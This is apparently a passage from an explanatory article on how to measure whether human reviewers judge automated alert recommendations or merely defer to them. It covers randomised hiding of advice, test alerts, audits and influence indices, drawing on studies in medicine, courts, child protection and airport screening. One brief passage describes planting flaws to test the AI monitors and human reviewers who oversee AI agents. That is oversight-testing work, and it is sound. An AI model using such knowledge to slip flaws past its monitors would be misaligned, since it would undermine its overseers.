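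The team could make blanks less informative by also hiding a random half of the "escalate" recommendations. In the invented queue, 943 alerts would then be blank and 12 of them (1.3%) would be real, compared with 0.45% when blanks always mean "close". The reviewer in the Bayesian example initially gives an alert a 10% chance of being real. A blank should lower that estimate to 2.4% if blanks always mean "close", but only to 6.6% if half of the "escalate" recommendations are also hidden, which is still above the 5% cut-off for escalating.

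"Escalate" recommendations help the hypothetical reviewer catch two more real cases, so hiding half of them would lose about one. Hiding all the "close" recommendations as well would let the reviewer catch only one more, so the team would gain nothing overall.

Leaving the recommendation blank might still be better than printing "close", even if both convey the same information. A blank leaves no recommendation on record for the reviewer to contradict, so it should reduce the fear of blame. It won't prevent double counting if reviewers read the blank as evidence. None of these studies compared a printed "close" with a blank that means the same thing, but a team could do so by assigning the two at random.

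The meaning of a blank also depends on which advice the team hides. Suppose the system in the earlier confidence example shows "close" on the 846 alerts at 99.8% and nothing on the 40 at 95%. One in 20 of the blank alerts is real, so reviewers would learn to look carefully at them. This could help reviewers find the two real alerts among the 40, but might make them even less likely to question the other 846.

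Some experimental evidence supports showing advice selectively. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that advises only when it predicts that advice will help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with constant advice. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, Noti and Chen's work also shows that withholding some advice makes people rely more on the rest. This helps if the remaining advice is right, but it raises *h* for any wrong recommendations the system still shows.

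### Pointing to an alert without recommending anything

The system can also flag a case as important without proposing a decision. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with explicit advice in a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. They had about 300 chess players, including 36 with official master titles, from 55 countries play full games. In some games, an AI showed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

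Players did better when they saw the best move or received only an alert than when they had no help. Those who saw the best move did best at that moment, but then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on later moves. Those who received only the alert slowed down and thought more carefully, and their later moves improved too. For experts, the alert alone provided more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move. Less experienced players gained less from the alert.

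The AI's moves were almost always right, so wrong advice did not cause the harm. The break-even rule leaves out effects on later decisions, so it would count the explicit moves as a pure gain. A fuller version would add the harm from worse decisions on later cases to the right-hand side.

Poulidis and colleagues think that explicit advice interrupted the players' own reasoning and reduced their effort. Another possible explanation is that a strong move can lead to a position that only a strong player can handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move is chosen assuming the best follow-up, and that recommending it can hurt people who can't play that follow-up.

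If difficult positions caused the later mistakes, the result applies to long investigations in which one step leads to the next, but not to a queue of unrelated alerts. If people made the mistakes because they were putting in less effort, the same could happen on the next alert, even an unrelated one. In the tissue-sample experiment, people repeated an AI's mistakes after losing access to it, which gives some reason to expect effects that outlast the advice.

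Alert review also differs from chess in that every alert has already been flagged as important before a person sees it. Reviewers would probably read a second flag labeled "look carefully" as "escalate". For the second flag to work as it did in chess, it would have to appear on alerts that are hard to decide, including some that turn out to be harmless.

### Systems that learn when to show advice

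The values of *g* and *h* differ between people and can change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI in routine diagnosis, found that radiologists' patterns of agreement with the AI changed over time and differed persistently between individuals. So the best display for one reviewer may be wrong for a colleague, or for the same reviewer a year later.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues let software choose the display based on the AI's uncertainty and facts about the person, such as their skill and how much they enjoy mental effort. An earlier version, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the software four options for each decision: no support, a recommendation with an explanation, an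 explanation alone, or support on request. The software learns from records of earlier decisions which sequence of displays best serves a chosen goal, such as accuracy on the current task or how much people learn, measured on later tasks without AI.

According to a 2026 article by Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, people whose displays the software optimised for accuracy did significantly better in both experiments than people who always received the answer. In many cases, they also did better than either people or the AI alone. The first comparison doesn't by itself show that adapting to each person caused the improvement, since showing everyone fewer answers might have worked as well.

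*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) describes Modiste, a related tool that learns which kind of support suits each new person as they work. It can factor in the cost of the support, much as the break-even rule includes *t*.

Software can selectively withhold wrong advice only if it has a signal that the advice is wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experts who worked with AI agents in a competitive question-answering game. When an expert and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at showing which was right, so withholding advice based on confidence would have achieved little. It may also have been unnecessary. The experts missed correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and followed wrong ones in only 1.7%, and the teams did better than either the experts or the AI agents alone.

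The choice of goal is just as important in an alert queue. For the invented reviewer, showing the "close" recommendations produces 29 more correct decisions per 1,000 alerts, and showing the "escalate" recommendations produces 18 fewer. Software rewarded for accuracy would learn to show "close" and hide "escalate", which is the opposite of what a team worried about missed cases needs. The team would have to base the reward on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The team would also have to investigate a random sample of closed alerts, because the software can't learn from a missed case that nobody discovers.

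## How can a team tell whether its reviewers are judging or merely agreeing?

If reviewers override 2% of recommendations, the system may be right 98% of the time, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since an operator who never overrides a fallible machine "is not reviewing". The comparison works over thousands of alerts but can mislead over a few hundred. In the invented queue, 0.45% of the "close" recommendations are wrong, so a batch of 200 has a 40% chance of containing no errors, and a perfect reviewer would then override nothing.

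A higher override rate doesn't prove good judgement either. With the advice on the screen, the invented reviewer overrides 20 of the 886 "close" recommendations, or 2.3%, which is five times the system's error rate. Nineteen of those 20 overrides are wasted escalations, and the reviewer still closes three of the four real cases that the system marked "close".

The overall override rate can also hide neglect of one kind of recommendation. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a recruiting manager who reads the applications a tool marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager was trained to review every score. A team should therefore calculate override rates, like overreliance rates, separately for "close" and "escalate" recommendations. It has to run a test to learn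 whether reviewers would have decided differently without the recommendation, or whether they catch errors.

### Hiding the advice on a random share of alerts

The system makes and stores a recommendation for every alert, and software hides a random share of these recommendations from reviewers. The team then measures conformity as how much more often reviewers' decisions match the stored recommendation when they can see it than when they can't.

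The trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with a judge who chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of 943 cases where it was hidden and 75.5% of 948 where it was visible. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). By the earlier formula, *J* is (0.755 − 0.699)/(1 − 0.699), or 0.19, so the judge switched in about a fifth of the cases that would otherwise have gone against the recommendation. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence on courts and also finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far.

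It is harder to tell whether the advice causes mistakes, because a team usually learns the truth only about the alerts it escalates. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of real cases, and every real case is either caught or missed, so per 1,000 alerts

misses with advice − misses without = catches without − catches with.

Suppose reviewers catch 15 real cases per 1,000 alerts without advice and 16 with it. The advice has prevented one miss, whether the 1,000 alerts contain 20 real cases or 200. The team still doesn't know how many cases it misses with the advice, which would be four if there are 20 real cases and 184 if there are 200. The comparison also requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the reviewer's decision, so whoever investigates the escalated alerts should not know whether the reviewer saw a recommendation.

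Some teams can get outcomes from records kept outside the review process. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month trial at a child-protection agency in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random share of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. The researchers followed all 4,681 children through hospital records, which existed whether or not anyone had investigated the family.

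Injury-related admissions were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Yet the teams didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Measuring only agreement might therefore have shown little influence. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew attention to information it didn't cover, such as recent changes in a family. A team that hides advice should compare outcomes as well as agreement.

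The trial also shows that hiding advice on live cases can do harm, although a p-value so close to 0.05 leaves some doubt about how much. A team can limit the risk by hiding the advice on only a small share of alerts and sending an alert to a second person whenever the reviewer closes it but the hidden advice was "escalate". In the invented queue, an unaided reviewer closes 52 such alerts per 1,000, so hiding the advice on 10% of alerts would require about five extra checks per 1,000 alerts. The analysis would still use the first reviewer's decision.

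Alert teams could copy two details of the Colorado trial. The researchers randomised by household, so a family reported twice stayed in the same group. An alert team could randomise by customer or device, so that reviewers who see advice on one alert don't remember it when judging another about the same customer or device without advice. Outcomes also need time to appear. When Grimon and Mills looked only at children referred in the first year, whom they could follow for longer, the estimated effect rose from 0.050 to 0.062. A fraud team could allow every payment the same number of days to draw a complaint before counting misses.

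### How many alerts does the comparison need?

Suppose that when the system wrongly recommends closing a real case, reviewers miss 20% of such cases without the advice and 40% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of wrong-advice cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² = 78.5,

or 79 after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection.

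If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a team needs about 1,570 alerts per group to get 78.5 wrong recommendations, or 3,140 alerts across both groups. The invented queue has only four wrong "close" recommendations per 1,000 alerts, so the team would need about 19,600 alerts per group. The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, so the team needs more alerts if a few reviewers with different habits make most of the decisions.

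If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a team that hides the advice on only 10% of alerts would need about 730 alerts with hidden advice and 6,600 with visible advice. This exposes fewer than half as many alerts to the risk but more than doubles the total, so the test takes longer.

### Inserting test alerts with known answers

A team can avoid the long wait for rare errors by inserting test alerts in which the automated recommendation is always wrong. It then needs 158 test alerts instead of about 39,000 live ones.

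To build test alerts, the team takes real cases it has already confirmed, changes the names, dates and amounts, and feeds them into the queue. A random half carry a wrong "close" recommendation and the rest carry none. The alerts without a recommendation will blend in only if the team also hides advice on some live alerts. The queue should also include harmless test alerts, some with wrong "escalate" recommendations, so that the team can tell good judgement from a readiness to escalate everything. Some tests of both kinds should carry correct advice, because otherwise a reviewer who spots a test knows to override the recommendation.

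Comparing how many real cases reviewers catch without advice and with wrong advice helps to identify the problem. If they catch 80% without advice and 60% with wrong advice, the recommendation is misleading them. If they catch 60% either way, they probably need better evidence, more training or more time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking both figures, the first as a sign of competence and the second as a sign of vigilance.

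The ICO's *Human review* guidance lists a similar exercise, "mystery shopping", as an option, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such a test for AI companies whose staff review flagged actions by AI agents. The test measures the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Planting flaws before the monitors run tests the monitors as well as the reviewers, while inserting alerts into the queue tests only the reviewers. If monitors flag half of the planted flaws and reviewers catch 80% of those, the whole process catches only 40%.

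Inserted tests can't show how often the system makes mistakes in real work, and their results apply only to the kinds of mistakes the team thought to include. Confirmed cases are probably easier than the ones nobody recognised, because somebody did recognise them. The team can make the set harder by including cases that reviewers wrongly closed, then learned about from a customer or another organisation. The team also has to intercept any test that a reviewer escalates before someone blocks an account or calls a family.

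### Do test results predict real detection?

Airports have used inserted tests for years. Software adds images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of the bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added the item. In the European Union, screeners who score below a threshold must take more training.

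*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Real bombs are too rare to check the projection data against, so the study used 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the items in 79% of the tests.

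Screeners who scored higher on the projected images were more likely to pass covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of passing, after adjustment for item, difficulty and checkpoint. That is the difference between a 79% chance of passing and about 85%. But screeners found projected items more often than real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real threats. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study cited by Buser and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

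The finding supports using inserted tests to compare reviewers or track a team over time. It is weaker evidence of how well reviewers resist wrong advice, because the X-ray machines in the study had no automatic explosive detection and so gave screeners no recommendation.

Comparing individual reviewers fairly takes many tests. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per airport screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average, if a score has consequences for the person. If ten alert reviewers shared 158 tests, each would see about 16, and the formula that fitted the airport data would give a reliability of only 0.27. The team could estimate its overall miss rate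 but shouldn't use the scores to rank or discipline anyone.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which screeners found about a third of the projected images unrealistic. At the airport in the study, the average score rose to more than 90% over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

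An alert team could show each test alert to a reviewer only once and compare scores on new tests with scores on those used for months, because reviewers may have told each other about the older ones. It could also train a simple model to distinguish test alerts from live ones using only their form, such as missing records or odd timestamps, because reviewers might notice the same differences the model finds.

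Tests can change the behaviour they measure. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and airports insert images of fictional threats into baggage X-rays partly to make threats less rare. Adding ten realistic test attacks to the invented queue would raise the number of apparently real cases from 20 to 30 per 1,000 alerts. Reviewers might then pay more attention than they did before the tests began, and become less attentive again if the team stopped testing.

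### Re-reviewing a sample of closed alerts

A team can use a blind audit to look for mistakes that both the system and the reviewer missed. The team draws a random sample of closed alerts, removes the recommendation and the first reviewer's decision, and gives them to an experienced person with enough time to investigate properly. The team should mix in some escalated alerts so that the auditor can't assume every alert was closed. Unlike routine blind second review, the audit happens after alerts are closed and covers only a sample.

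A team can audit closed alerts to estimate how many real cases it is closing, which it can't learn just by hiding the automated recommendation at random. Adding that estimate to the number of real cases found among escalated alerts gives the total, which the team can use to calculate its miss rate. The audit alone can't show whether the recommendations caused the misses. If the team also hides recommendations at random, it can audit closed alerts from both groups and compare the results.

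Small audits are easy to overinterpret. With advice, the invented reviewer closes 896 alerts, of which four are real. A random sample of 100 has a 62% chance of containing none of the four. When an audit of *n* closed alerts finds no misses, the true share of misses could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 100 alerts that is 3%, or 27 missed cases among the 896, which is more than all the real cases in the queue. A team would have to audit about 600 alerts and find no misses to bring the limit down to 0.5%.

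A team can use its audit time better by sampling more heavily from the closed alerts on which the system was unsure, then weighting the results. If it audits half of those alerts and one in 20 of the rest, each miss in the first group counts as two and each miss in the second as 20. It still needs to audit some alerts on which the system was confident, because they included half of the wrong "close" recommendations in the earlier confidence example.

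Auditors miss cases too, especially if the logs contain no sign of the attack. A team can measure how many they catch by mixing confirmed real cases into the audit. If auditors find 75% of those, the true number of missed cases is probably at least a third higher than the audit suggests, and more if the undiscovered cases are harder to spot. In its guidance, the ICO also calls for both a written plan that sets the sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate, and a way to overturn earlier decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

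### Separating influence from agreement

A team with a decide-first interface already has reviewers' first answers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that use these answers. It sorts each decision into one of eight patterns, according to whether the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were right or wrong. For example, right–wrong–wrong means the reviewer gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice, and wrong–right–wrong means the reviewer rejected correct advice.

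Their *influence index* measures how much closer people's answers move to the AI's, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

chance-adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

influence index = adjusted agreement of final answers − adjusted agreement of first answers.

In the invented queue, the reviewer and the system would agree on about 80% of alerts by chance, because both close most of them. Observed agreement rises only from 89.7% to 95%, but agreement adjusted for chance rises from 0.49 to 0.74. The influence index is the difference, 0.25.

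Campagner and colleagues applied the measures to four medical studies, with a reported total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions (the groups they describe add up to 314 clinicians). In each study, clinicians answered before seeing the advice:

| Study | Clinicians | Final answers that matched the AI | Answers changed to match the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |
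| Spinal X-ray | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| ECG | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Endoscopy | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |

The MRI and X-ray readers agreed with the AI about equally often, but the MRI readers had mostly reached the same answers on their own, while the X-ray readers had often changed theirs. The AI probably had a small influence on the MRI readers too. The paper reports an index of zero for them, but every subgroup in its breakdown has a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18.

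The paper's measure of automation bias is an odds ratio that compares how often people give up a correct answer for wrong advice with how often they keep it. Campagner and colleagues see no significant sign of bias when the ratio is near or below 1, but a ratio of 1 means that wrong advice overturns correct answers half the time. The invented reviewer scores 0.69 and so would show no significant sign of bias by this standard, despite accepting 72 of 102 wrong recommendations. The measure excludes 51 of those 72 cases, in which the reviewer had already made the same mistake as the system. Like the combined overreliance rate, it also pools both kinds of recommendation, so an alert team should calculate it separately for "close" recommendations.

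None of the four studies had a control group that looked twice without advice, so some of the changes may have come from the second look. In the endoscopy study, for instance, clinicians watched each video again before giving their final answer. A team could check this by leaving the recommendation off the second screen for a random share of alerts.

A team whose interface shows the recommendation first could use the same measures if, for a few weeks, reviewers answered a random share of alerts before seeing the advice. These first answers would serve as the unaided comparison. The test would be safer than hiding the advice completely, because reviewers would still see it before an alert closed. The earlier check for token first answers also applies here, and it requires some alerts where no advice follows.
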